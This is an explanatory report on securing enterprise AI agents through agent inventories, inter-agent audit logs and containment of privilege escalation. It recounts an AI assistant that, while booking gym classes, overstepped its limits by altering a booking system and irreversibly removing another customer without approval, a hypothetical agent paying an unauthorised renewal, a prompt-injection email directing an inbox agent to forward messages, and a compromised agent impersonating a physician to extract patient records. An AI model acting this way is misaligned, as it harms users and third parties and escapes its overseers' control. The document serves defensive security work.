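# Controls for enterprise AI agents: inventories, logs of data exchanged between agents, and containment of privilege escalation

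## Background on AI agents in companies

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can look up a customer's record, correct it, email the customer about the correction and then decide what to do next. Typical uses in a company include everyday office work (managing calendars, drafting policy documents), analyzing security data, and writing and deploying software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes these use cases for a planned project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

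Some companies use multi-agent systems, in which several agents pass tasks or data to each other. In these systems, data can move between agents without leaving a record. An agent that lacks permission for an action can also get another agent to take it, which security engineers call privilege escalation. Most of the controls against both problems come from ordinary computer security, which was developed for human users and predictable programs. When the US government asked for comments on agent security, respondents widely agreed that the established principles still apply but need adapting, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

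### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts its plan and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. Suppose an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, then continue using what it finds there, even though no programmer wrote those steps in advance.

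An AI agent depends on several components. The model interprets the request and proposes each step, but it cannot carry out the steps itself. The harness is the software that runs the model. It supplies instructions and context, carries out each proposed step, and returns the result to the model for the next round. Tools are the services the agent can use, such as email, a database or an expense system, and credentials such as keys and passwords give it access to them. The agent runs in an execution environment, such as a laptop, a server or a container, whose settings determine which files and networks the agent can reach.

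The meaning of "harness" varies. Anthropic uses the word for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses it for the software layer that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it similarly and distinguishes the harness from the platform, the commercial or institutional channel through which a user gets the agent. The software sense is more useful for security because software can block an action that an instruction can only discourage. However, OpenAI warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the rest of the machine; isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

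The harness also changes what an agent can do. Liu cites an early demonstration in which developers placed the model GPT-3.5 in an iterative loop and its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 48.1% to 95.1%. That was higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored in one attempt. Those models are long out of date, but a company still can't assess an agent by testing only its model. For security purposes, the same model with a different harness, different tools or wider credentials is a different system.

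Who operates each part also matters. A harness on an employee's laptop may run commands locally while sending prompts and tool results to a model provider. When an agent runs on a provider's platform, the provider usually manages the infrastructure and keeps customers separate, while the company decides who may start an agent, which data it may access and when a person must approve an action. The company may then depend on the provider for some of the evidence it needs after an incident.

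### How agents hand work to each other

Commonly, an orchestrating agent receives the whole task, splits it up and gives the pieces to other agents, often called sub-agents. Developers may set up the sub-agents beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) explains that some systems can also create sub-agents while they run. Six national cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote the guidance.

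An orchestrator paying a supplier might ask a retrieval agent to fetch the purchase order, another agent to compare it with the invoice, and a third to enter the payment. Each request is an inter-agent message, which contains a task and any context the sender includes. The receiving agent also needs some authority to do its part. Delegation means that one principal (a term explained below) gives another a task and some authority to carry it out.

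Both failures can start at this handover, because the sender can include more data than the task requires and the receiver can act on a request without checking whether the party behind it was authorized to make it. Liu lists delegation to sub-agents among the routes to privilege escalation. Reconstructing events afterwards is also difficult. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical case of planning, retrieval and execution agents that together approve a wrong payment. Each agent worked within a limited scope and the logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to tell which component caused the error. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem in its own products, where sub-agents work in parallel and users no longer see a single thread of actions.

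### Principals, credentials and permissions

A principal is a person, agent or program to which an organisation can give permissions and attribute actions. The idea is older than AI agents. Microsoft's *Security Principal* says a principal is typically a human user but can also be an autonomous program, such as one that backs up a system. The six agencies recommend that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys, so that a system can distinguish it from other agents and from the employees it works for.

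When a principal makes a request, the system has to identify the principal, authenticate it (check that it is genuine) and decide whether to authorise the request. A permission allows a principal to perform a certain action on a certain resource, such as reading invoices but not changing them. The scope of a grant is all the resources and actions it covers. A credential is what the principal presents to support its request. The first definition of *credential* in NIST's glossary is "Evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority."

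A token is a piece of data that one system issues and another accepts as a credential. It can specify what the holder may do and when the permission expires. Many companies use OAuth 2.0, a standard for issuing and delivering tokens. The Model Context Protocol, the most widely discussed protocol for connecting agents to tools, also relies on it. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it, because the token contains no proof that the holder is its rightful owner. The same is true of a static API key, a fixed string that gives access to a service, often to all of it. This weakness matters a great deal for agents because they carry keys and tokens across networks and tools, and people leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs.

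Many employees give an agent their own login as a shortcut. The company's systems then cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's, and logs attribute both to the employee. Proper delegation gives the agent a separate identity linked to the employee's, so that logs can show which agent acted on behalf of which employee.

### One invoice and three ways to process it

None of these mechanisms by itself determines what an agent may do with its access. OpenAI illustrates this by comparing how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle an invoice. The employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and vendor record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to proceed or ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses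 among its tools, and adapts when information is missing. All three produce the same payment for an approved, routine invoice.

Suppose the document-signing subscription that the invoice process depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and refers it to a manager. The conventional software has no rule for renewals, so it stops. The agent may infer that renewal would help it finish its task, and try to pay. Its credential is valid, so if the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, the payment passes every technical check. But nobody has authorised a new contract. OpenAI proposes tying the agent's authority to the task and placing an approval step outside the agent, so that routine invoices go through and new commitments go to a person.

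The invoice case is hypothetical, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a real one in August. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, changed an Australian booking system to reserve places beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The user had not explicitly approved either step.

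Those agents went wrong while pursuing a legitimate request, but outsiders can also steer an agent on purpose. One method is prompt injection, where an attacker places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching a user's inbox finds an email telling it to forward the last ten messages to an outside address, and a vulnerable model may comply. The attacker needs no password, because the agent already has access to the inbox. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text and monitors traffic for attacks, but says that even together these defences offer no guarantee.

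A company therefore has to ask what would happen if the agent did the wrong thing anyway. OpenAI uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm an agent could still cause after all enforced controls are applied. This differs from the agent's reachable surface, which covers the data it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send to. For example, an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies has a wide reachable surface, since it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders. Requiring a person to approve every reply shrinks the blast radius, but the records the agent has read could still leave by another permitted path. Disclosure is also hard to undo, so read access alone can create a large blast radius.

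### A bank, a hospital and two claims

Two further examples involve more than one agent and come from McKinsey's playbook for technology executives, *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security* (Klein, Lewis and colleagues, 2025). Both are illustrations; documented cases of privilege escalation belong with the discussion of how such attacks work. The playbook also cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations reported risky behaviour by agents.

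In the bank example, a customer support agent trying to resolve a query shares the customer's transaction history with a fraud-detection agent outside the bank, along with personal information that the other agent does not need. The bank neither logs nor audits the exchange, so the leak goes unnoticed. McKinsey calls this "untraceable data leakage". The example involves no attacker, and the support agent may well have had permission to consult the fraud-detection agent, but it sent too much data and the bank kept no record.

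In the hospital example, an attacker has compromised a scheduling agent, which then requests patient records from a clinical-data agent and falsely presents the request as coming from a licensed physician. The clinical-data agent has legitimate access to the records and releases them without triggering a security alert, so the scheduling agent doesn't have to break into the records system. McKinsey calls this "cross-agent task escalation".

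Controls can act at different points in these examples. A preventive control stops the harmful action from taking effect. In the bank, a filter could remove the unneeded personal details before the message left, and in the hospital, the records system could require proof that a physician had made the request. A detective control, such as a log or an alert, makes the event visible, but it helps only if a person or a program examines the output and responds. Containment limits the damage once something has gone wrong, for example by confining the agent to a restricted environment or cutting off its access. Some controls serve more than one of these purposes. A network rule that blocks unapproved destinations prevents a transfer, and its record of the blocked attempt may be the first sign that someone has manipulated the agent.

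McKinsey claims that a consistent portfolio of AI agents (a maintained inventory of the agents and their owners, access and connections), together with robust logging, lets a company monitor the data its agents exchange and so mitigates the risk of untraceable leakage. It also claims that a contingency plan and a sandbox, combined with identity and access management and guardrails, "can effectively isolate" an agent that tries to escalate its privileges through another. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts the files, processes and network an agent can reach, and a guardrail is a check that can block, change or escalate an agent's inputs, outputs or actions.

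The playbook is advice from consultants and reports no test of either claim. Both are plausible, but logging could make every leak at the bank traceable without reducing the number of leaks, since recording a message does not retrieve customer details already sent to an outside company. A test would have to measure how many exchanges the log captures, whether anyone finds the excess data in them and, separately, whether agents send out less of it.

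The claim about isolation combines four controls that work in different ways. If access management refuses the scheduling agent's request, the records never leave and there is little to isolate. If it allows the request, the company has to detect the attack before it can act on the contingency plan, and in McKinsey's own example no alert went off. Stopping the agent may not be enough. OpenAI cautions that ending a task might leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. Evidence for the claim would need to show which of the four controls stopped the escalation, and how many patient records the clinical-data agent had released by then.

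## Inventories of AI agents

To keep an agent inventory, also called a registry, staff find the agents that exist, register each one, give it an owner, decide whether to approve it, review it when something changes, and retire it when nobody needs it any more. Many other controls depend on the inventory, because a security team can't review the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners, who agreed almost unanimously that the inventory has to come first. One said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex."

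### Finding the agents

The hardest agents to find are shadow agents, which run in an organisation without the knowledge or approval of those responsible for it. They often start with something ordinary, such as an employee writing a script to save time or switching on a feature in a subscription service.

The identity provider, the system that manages a company's accounts and logins, shows the agents that have their own account. Some agents get one automatically. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists every agent that employees build in Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025). But many agents use a shared account or a human user's account, so they don't show up as agents in the identity provider's records. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud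 Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, in which respondents could give several answers. Only 36% said that their agents have dedicated identities, while 43% reported shared service accounts and 31% reported agents that operate as a human user.

Cloud platforms and software services have management interfaces that can list the agents a customer has built there. These are the natural place to find agents that run entirely on a provider's servers, such as GitHub's cloud coding agent, which leaves no trace on the developer's laptop. But each interface covers only its own platform, and companies use many. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 43% of organisations reported four or more agent platforms and 5% reported a single one. A company will also not know to query a platform that an employee signed up for privately.

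Network monitoring compares the destinations of outgoing traffic with a catalogue of known services. It works well for people using chatbots in a browser. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why it works less well for agents. The monitor detects a connection to a model provider but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same. It also misses laptops outside the company network, unless they run a special client, and models that run on the laptop itself. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, but its tool can't discover applications missing from it.

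A scan of the device can identify the agent program. The simplest scan lists installed software, which finds commercial products but not a home-made agent of a few dozen lines of Python. Such an agent is hard to recognise by behaviour alone, because ordinary developer tools also keep connections open and run commands. Canale and Soulis describe a program by its behaviour, β, and by the identities of the software and the remote service, ι. If an agent and an ordinary script have the same β and differ only in ι, a detector that uses only β must treat them alike, so it either misses the agent or falsely flags the script.

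Their own Windows detector therefore combines the two kinds of evidence. It checks whether a program is connected to a known model service and has also started a command shell, and it examines configuration files, installed software and traces of past use. They tested it by running each of 12 synthetic agents five times. It found every agent in at least three of the five runs and flagged none of nine harmless workloads. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged all three scripts built to imitate an agent's behaviour, as well as a routine software installation.

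These results come from one workstation, and the researchers changed two of the detector's rules after seeing it fail on the same test set. The scan missed an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan, an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, and an agent that reached its model through an intermediary missing from the catalogue. In 40 scans at random moments, it found an agent that connected intermittently 15 times. If that agent ran all day, hourly scans would probably catch it within a working day, because eight independent scans would all miss it about 2% of the time at that rate. Hourly scans would rarely catch a script that runs for five seconds each morning. Continuous recording of processes and connections could catch the script, but Canale and Soulis did not test this.

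A company has to combine these sources, then work out which entries describe the same agent. The same agent might appear as a service account in one list and as an unnamed Python process in another.

### A sample record

Once staff find an agent, they register it. The made-up record below describes the hospital scheduling agent in McKinsey's scenario before the attack.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
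| Owner | Head of outpatient scheduling, with a technical contact in IT |
| Purpose | Book, move and cancel outpatient appointments |
| Model | Provider, model name and exact version |
| Host | The hospital's own cloud account, production environment |
| Data | Appointment calendar, patient names and contact details |
| Tools | Calendar service, version 2.3 |
| Permitted actions | Read, create, move and cancel appointments |
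| Credentials | The agent's own identity, with a short-lived token for the calendar |
| Agents it may call | Reminder agent |
| Status | Approved; review in six months or after any change |

The credentials field identifies keys and tokens without containing them, because an inventory of working keys would be an attractive target for attackers. The permitted actions field lists fewer actions than the tool supports. For example, a calendar service may be able to export a whole clinic's schedule. OpenAI warns that connecting an agent to a tool does not authorise every capability the tool offers.

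In McKinsey's scenario, the compromised scheduling agent asks a clinical-data agent for patient records. The sample record does not list the clinical-data agent among the agents that the scheduling agent may call. The request still goes through unless some component checks it against the record. An investigator can also use the record to see that the request was abnormal.

Elsayed and Jones, of the AI governance company Credo AI, propose a similar document called an agent card. It lists the agent's owner and connected tools, states how autonomous the agent is, and gives evidence that it has only the access it needs. They recommend that software generate the card from the agent platform's own data, because a form that someone fills in once soon goes out of date.

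### Why the connections matter

A list of each agent's own permissions can badly understate what the agent can obtain. One healthcare practitioner told Elsayed and Jones that an employee with access to protected health information can create an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access. The colleague can then get the information by asking the agent. An access review that covered only people would miss this, because the colleague's own permissions have not changed.

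The same thing can happen through a chain of agents. Suppose the hospital's reminder agent is allowed to call the clinical-data agent so it can tell patients whether to fast before a test, and the scheduling agent is allowed to call the reminder agent. Both inventory records look reasonable when read separately, but together they show a possible route from the scheduling agent to clinical records.

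A company can find such routes by treating the inventory as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it may call. An agent's potential reach is its own access plus that of every agent it can get to by following the arrows. This is an upper limit, since an agent along the way may refuse the request or return only a small part of what it can read. Reach is easy to calculate once the inventory includes the arrows. The calculation also shows which agents an incident could affect, which is why practitioners in the interviews wanted to see these second- and third-degree connections.

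*AgentFlow* (2026) extends the idea to tools, arguing that the record should show which agents can call which tools, which resources those tools reach, how information passes through memory, and which guardrails protect high-impact actions. Without the link from tool to resource, a reviewer who sees the entry "calendar service" can't tell what the service gives access to.

### Owners, approval and changes

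The owner is the person who can explain why an agent exists, answer for what it does and decide whether it should continue. Many agents lack one. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey mentioned above, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer was between 26% and 50% of agents. Responsibility for access is also spread across different teams. Baron reports that when respondents were asked which team decides how agents log in and what they can reach, 28% said security, followed by development or engineering at 21% and IT at 19%. Another 9% said there was no clear owner.

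Approval usually depends on somebody submitting the agent for review during a purchase or software release, and many agents go through neither. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends starting the review process whenever an agent is created, whether it begins as a plug-in, a no-code workflow or an internal script. Its creator would have to name an owner, document the agent's purpose and submit its permissions for review.

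An approval covers the agent as it was when reviewed. Later changes to its model, tools, data or connections can make the approval obsolete, and changes to tools are easy to miss. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's calendar service releases a version that can attach files to invitations and send them to outside addresses. The scheduling agent still has permission only to create appointments, but creating one can now send a document out of the hospital. If the service runs on the supplier's servers, this feature may appear without anyone at the hospital installing it.

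Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that an MCP tool server presents the model with tool names, descriptions in ordinary language and lists of parameters. The model relies on these to decide which tool to call and how, so even a change of wording can affect what the agent does. As well as a version number, the inventory should therefore keep a copy of the descriptions and parameters that the reviewer saw, so that software can compare them with the current ones and reopen the approval if they differ.

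### Retirement

Retiring an agent means stopping it and removing its access. The main danger is that nobody does either, leaving an unattended agent with working credentials. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of organisations reported reviewing permissions and 59% reported clearly documenting agents' purposes, but only 21% had a formal decommissioning process and 19% were highly confident that they fully retire their agents.

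Retiring an agent abruptly can also cause trouble. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) cites the left-pad incident, in which the removal of one trivial package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, disrupted thousands of projects that depended on it. The connections recorded in an inventory show who would lose a service if an agent were retired. The paper's prototype registry also keeps a log of each agent's status changes that users can add to but not edit. The paper argues that each entry should include a time and a reason, so that a later reader can tell whether an agent was replaced or was shut down as unsafe.

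Canale and Soulis offer a simple model of what happens if retirement falls behind. Let X be the number of unapproved tools and scripts in a company. Each month the company retires a share δ of them. A fraction φ are agents or other programs that can create more, and each of these creates σ new ones. The A employees who use unapproved agents each create ρ more. Then

X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X + ρ · A

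If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially; otherwise it levels off. In their illustrative numbers, raising the monthly retirement rate from 5% to 15% turns exponential growth into a plateau of ten items per employee. They know of no measurement of σ, so we can't tell from the model whether any real company is near the threshold. The model does show that retirement depends on finding agents, because a company can retire only the agents it has found, apart from those that employees abandon.

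### The agent bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can look up which of its programs use that component. An agent bill of materials would do the same for an agent's model, prompts, tools and tool servers, and would also list the agent's permissions and connections, which a software bill of materials leaves out.

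One such proposal, *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), keeps existing bills of materials for software and models and adds a layer that covers the agent's owner and purpose, the permissions and side effects of its tools, and its relations with other agents, including delegation and shared memory. Software can compare two versions of the bill automatically, so if a developer gives an agent a new tool or removes an approval step, the checks that run before release show the change. The comparison would reveal the calendar update only if the hospital regenerated the bill when the supplier changed its service.

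The agent bill of materials is still a proposal, not an established standard, and several versions compete. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) supplies another format and a program that checks whether a file follows it. *MCP Pitfall Lab* describes a format for tool servers. OpenAI treats a bill of materials as one part of an agent's identity, alongside the running program and the task, and points companies to a generator from the security foundation OWASP. A format check shows only that a file has the right fields. The file's contents may not match the running agent, because an attacker who changes a tool has no reason to update the file.

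### Central directories, agent cards and federated registries

Agents can also use a registry to find a tool or another agent to do a job. Singh and colleagues compare five registry designs, which differ mainly in who keeps the records and why readers should trust them.

A central directory keeps all records in one place. The MCP Registry is a public directory of tool servers. Publishers must log in through GitHub, a code-hosting service, and must prove they control a company's domain before using it in a server's name. The registry stores descriptions of the servers but not their code, so a listing does not guarantee that the code is safe. Entra Agent ID is a central directory for use within a company, and it connects to the access policies the company already applies to employees. A central directory lets administrators change an agent's status in one place, but it depends on a single operator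 and contains only registered agents.

In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced, each agent publishes its own card, a small file at a standard address on its web domain. (This differs from the agent card that Elsayed and Jones propose for human reviewers.) The file lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in. Cards are easy to set up and need no central operator. But whoever writes a card benefits from how it describes the agent. An encrypted web connection can show that the card came from a particular domain, but not that the agent works as described. Scattered cards also don't give a company a complete list of its agents.

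Federated registries let several organisations run their own directories and search across them. In the AGNTCY directory, each record's name is a fingerprint computed from its contents, so an altered copy gets a different name. The NANDA index keeps a signed pointer of at most 120 bytes for each agent, which links to a longer description containing signed claims. Those claims can expire within minutes, and their issuers can revoke them sooner. These measures make forged and outdated records easier to detect, but a valid signature doesn't prove that a claim is true.

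Singh and colleagues favour federation for agents that work across organisations, but they are deploying NANDA and the AGNTCY directory themselves, and their comparison reports no measurements. A central directory is the simplest way for a hospital to keep track of the agents it runs. Federation is more useful for cases like the bank McKinsey describes, whose support agent deals with a fraud-detection agent at another company.

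### Hiding unapproved agents from other agents

A registry that other agents search can enforce some of its records by leaving unapproved agents out of the results. In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) tried this with six human-resources agents on Amazon's AgentCore platform. They built the agents from three models, each hosted in two ways, and put them all in one registry.

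Every agent in the registry starts as a draft, which other agents can't find. It becomes approved after passing a set of tests, with thresholds such as 0.90 for correctness and 0.70 for helpfulness. It is published after it keeps passing and a person signs off. The registry marks it as deprecated if its scores fall, a better version replaces it, or its last test is too old. It is retired after a grace period, once other users have moved away and traffic has stopped. No agent can advance without the required evidence, and a serious failure such as a data breach returns a published agent directly to draft.

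In the trial, four agents reached published status. The two agents built on Amazon's Nova Pro model stayed at approved status because their helpfulness score fell to 0.22 in longer conversations. When an orchestrating agent searched for help with a compliance check, the registry returned only published agents. Kang and Wang put the cost of weekly re-testing at $2.10 per agent per month.

The study shows that the mechanism can work on a small scale, but it describes the rules inconsistently. Under its definitions, deprecated agents remain discoverable with a warning, but in its results the search excludes them. It also lists one Nova Pro agent as passing the first round with a correctness score of 0.80, below the stated threshold of 0.90. The researchers used invented tool data, backdated records to test whether overdue agents were detected, and simulated the demotion.

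Hiding an unapproved agent from searches may not block calls to it, because another agent that already has its address could call it without searching. The study did not test whether such a call would fail. Kang and Wang list fixed addresses among the usual problems in companies without this kind of registry. To block these calls, the receiving agent or a gateway in front of it would have to check the caller's identity and the status of both agents on every request. The approval tests mostly measure quality, so a hospital scheduling agent could score perfectly on correctness and helpfulness and still have access to records it doesn't need.

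### What companies report about their agents

Most figures on how well companies know their agents come from four Cloud Security Alliance surveys, each commissioned by a company that sells security or identity products for agents.

| Sponsor | Responses and dates | Main figures on visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418, January 2026 | 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year; 68% claimed high visibility |
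| Strata Identity | 285, September–October 2025 | 21% had a real-time registry; 28% could trace agents' actions in all environments |
| Zenity | 445, September and November 2025 | 54% reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents |
| Aembit | 228, January 2026 | 68% could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's |

In the past year, 82% of survey respondents had discovered at least one unknown AI agent, and 41% had done so several times (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Alliance announced that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the figure would include a company that found an agent in March and registered it the same day. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article published by Token Security (Simko, 2026), describes the survey question as covering any "AI agent or autonomous workflow" created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams, which may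 include automations with no language model.

A company can have high visibility into its agents and still discover unknown ones, because a company that searches well will find more. If the two percentages refer to the same respondents, at least half reported both. Some of the remaining 18% may have found nothing because they never looked. The survey doesn't distinguish them from companies that searched and found nothing, and it doesn't include a count of the agents that are still unknown.

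The 21% figure excludes respondents who had records but did not update them in real time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 32% were in this group, so about half had some kind of record. Another 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Among respondents with registries, 60% used a custom or standalone database and 42% used an identity provider, with some using more than one system.

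In Token Security's survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 47% in Zenity's. Both companies surveyed IT and security professionals about their own organisations, a few months apart, so differences in wording or in who answered may explain much of the gap. Token Security also reports data exposure at 61%, which appears to be a share of the organisations that had an incident. If so, it is about 40% of the whole sample.

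The Cloud Security Alliance discloses that Token Security, Strata and Zenity each financed their survey and helped write the questions. All three sell products that address the problems the surveys cover. The funding does not make the answers false, and the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. But the respondents reported their impressions, which nobody checked against their companies' systems. An online sample of a few hundred professionals may also overrepresent people who already worry about agents.

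The figures also don't show whether companies with better inventories have fewer incidents. That would require comparing incident counts at similar companies with and without a working inventory. Testing the inventory itself would be easier. A company could plant a known number of harmless test agents on its laptops, cloud accounts and subscription services, and count how many appear in the inventory within a week.

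## Logging the data agents pass to each other

An agent inventory shows which agents can exchange data, but a company needs an audit log to find out what they did exchange. An audit log is a protected record that staff can use to establish who did what and under whose authority. The bank in McKinsey's example had no such log, so nobody noticed its support agent sending unneeded personal details to an outside fraud-detection agent. McKinsey advises companies to authenticate and log communication between agents. This takes more work than it may seem because agents exchange data in several ways, only one of which resembles a conversation.

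### Five routes between agents

The table adds some made-up details to the bank example.

| Route | Example at the bank | Where the bank can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | The support agent sends a customer's transactions to the fraud-detection agent | The gateway that outgoing messages pass through |
| Shared memory | The support agent saves a note about the customer, and a marketing agent retrieves it a month later | The memory store, on every write and read |
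| File | An agent exports disputed payments to a shared drive, where a reporting agent opens them | The storage service |
| Business record | The support agent pastes the customer's profile into a ticket, which a billing agent reads the next day | The ticket system |
| Tool call | An agent sends a letter to a translation service, which itself runs on an agent | The tool gateway and the tool |

The customer sees only the final answer, such as "This payment was genuine." A log of final answers would contain that sentence but none of the five transfers. Such a log is adequate for a simple chatbot, where the answer is nearly all that leaves the system. A company that started with chatbots may still have only this kind of log.

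Direct messages are the easiest to log because the sender and the receiver both take part. When agents share data through memory, files or tickets, weeks may pass between the write and the read, and the write doesn't identify which agents will read the data. The log therefore has to cover reads as well as writes. If a ticket system records edits but not views, the log won't show when the billing agent obtained the customer's profile.

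### The bank example, entry by entry

Suppose a customer asks the bank's support agent about a card payment. The agent looks the customer up in a database, which returns the transaction history along with a full profile. It sends all of this to the fraud-detection agent, receives a risk score, writes a note in the ticket and answers the customer. A good log would have an entry for each of these steps. The entry for the outgoing message might look like this:

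| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:14:09 UTC |
| Trace identifier | 7f3a… |
| Task and parent task | T-812, created by T-811 |
| Initiating person | Customer C-20718, signed in through the bank's app |
| Sending agent | Support agent, version 4.1 |
| Receiving agent | Fraud-detection agent at an outside company |
| Data categories | Transaction history, name, home address, date of birth |
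| Policy decision | Allowed: approved destination for fraud checks |
| Result | Delivered; risk score received |

An investigator can spot the leak from the data categories, since a check on one card payment shouldn't require a home address. The policy decision shows how it happened, because the rule covered only the destination and not the content. The investigator can trace the parent task, T-811, back to the customer's question to establish why the bank sent any data. Even if nobody reads the entry at the time, the bank can use it later to identify which customers to notify.

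The data categories field is also the hardest to fill in. The gateway can read the time and destination directly, but it needs a way to recognise a home address in free text. If the support agent labels its own messages, any labelling mistakes it makes will appear in the log.

The sample entry covers most of the minimum that OpenAI recommends collecting, which also includes any required approvals and links to existing security records. OpenAI notes that an access gateway records what the agent attempted and with what authority, the device or server shows what state the agent was in, and the harness can help explain the purpose. A log should also distinguish blocked attempts from actions that took effect. If the gateway had blocked the message to the fraud-detection company, the bank would still need to fix the agent but would not need to notify customers.

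Experts disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. McKinsey wants companies to record prompts, internal state changes and intermediate reasoning along with the actions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a logging system that leaves reasoning out. It argues that reasoning varies between models and versions and raises privacy concerns, and that the model provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Reasoning could help a developer work out why the support agent included the address, but an investigator needs only the message to establish that it did.

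### Joining entries from different systems

The log entries for one customer's question are spread across several systems, such as the app, the customer database, the outgoing gateway and the ticket system. To link them, the first system to handle the request generates a long random number called a trace identifier. Each system passes the identifier on with every call it makes and writes it in its own log, so a search for it finds all the entries. Many systems use the W3C Trace Context standard, which carries the identifier in a field named `traceparent`. The field also identifies the step that made the call, so software can arrange the entries into a tree showing which step led to which.

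The method breaks if one agent doesn't pass the number on. Suppose the support agent drops it when calling the gateway. The gateway finds no identifier and starts a new trace, b91c. A search for 7f3a now shows a customer's question, a database lookup and an answer, all of which look normal. A search for b91c shows personal data going to an outside company for no visible reason. The bank still has every entry but has lost the link between the two traces. An investigator could try to match the entries by time, which gets difficult if the agent serves dozens of customers at once. Task identifiers could also link the traces, if the agent didn't drop those too.

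Even if every agent passes the number on, it links only work connected by calls. When the billing agent reads a ticket that another agent wrote the day before, it starts a new task with a new trace, and nothing connects that trace to the agent that wrote the ticket. To connect the two, a company needs provenance, a record of where data came from and who wrote or changed it. The ticket system could store the writer's trace identifier next to each note. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the reading agent logs a fingerprint of each source it consulted, which an investigator can match with the fingerprint of what another agent wrote.

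Sampling can also leave gaps in the log. Engineers who use traces to find slow or broken software often keep only a fraction of them, which is enough for that purpose. An audit log needs every trace, because if the bank kept only one in ten, it would have a 90% chance of losing the one that showed the leak.

A trace identifier also doesn't prove who sent a request, because any program can copy one. Kube Agentic Networking, a group working on agent traffic in Kubernetes (a system for running software on clusters of servers), proposes sending the trace with the identifier of the user who delegated authority. That would fill in the "initiating person" field across systems. But a receiving system shouldn't treat the user's identifier as proof (signed delegation tokens serve that purpose), and the bank might not want to send its customers' identifiers to every outside service.

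### What the current standards provide

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and logs, so that tools from different suppliers can read each other's records. Its conventions for AI agents include standard names for operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool. In the April 2026 version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the entry for an agent call can hold the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model and the number of tokens used. The document lists no fields for the initiating person, the data categories or the policy decision, so the bank would have to add them.

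These conventions leave message content out of traces unless someone turns it on. This default is sensible for privacy, but a bank could install tracing and still miss the leak in McKinsey's example. The trace would show the support agent's expected call to the fraud-detection agent, but not the date of birth.

The conventions are also unfinished, with a status of "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing tools not to switch to the newer field names by default, so two systems in the same company may describe the same call differently. A company that keeps logs for years should store the version of the conventions with them.

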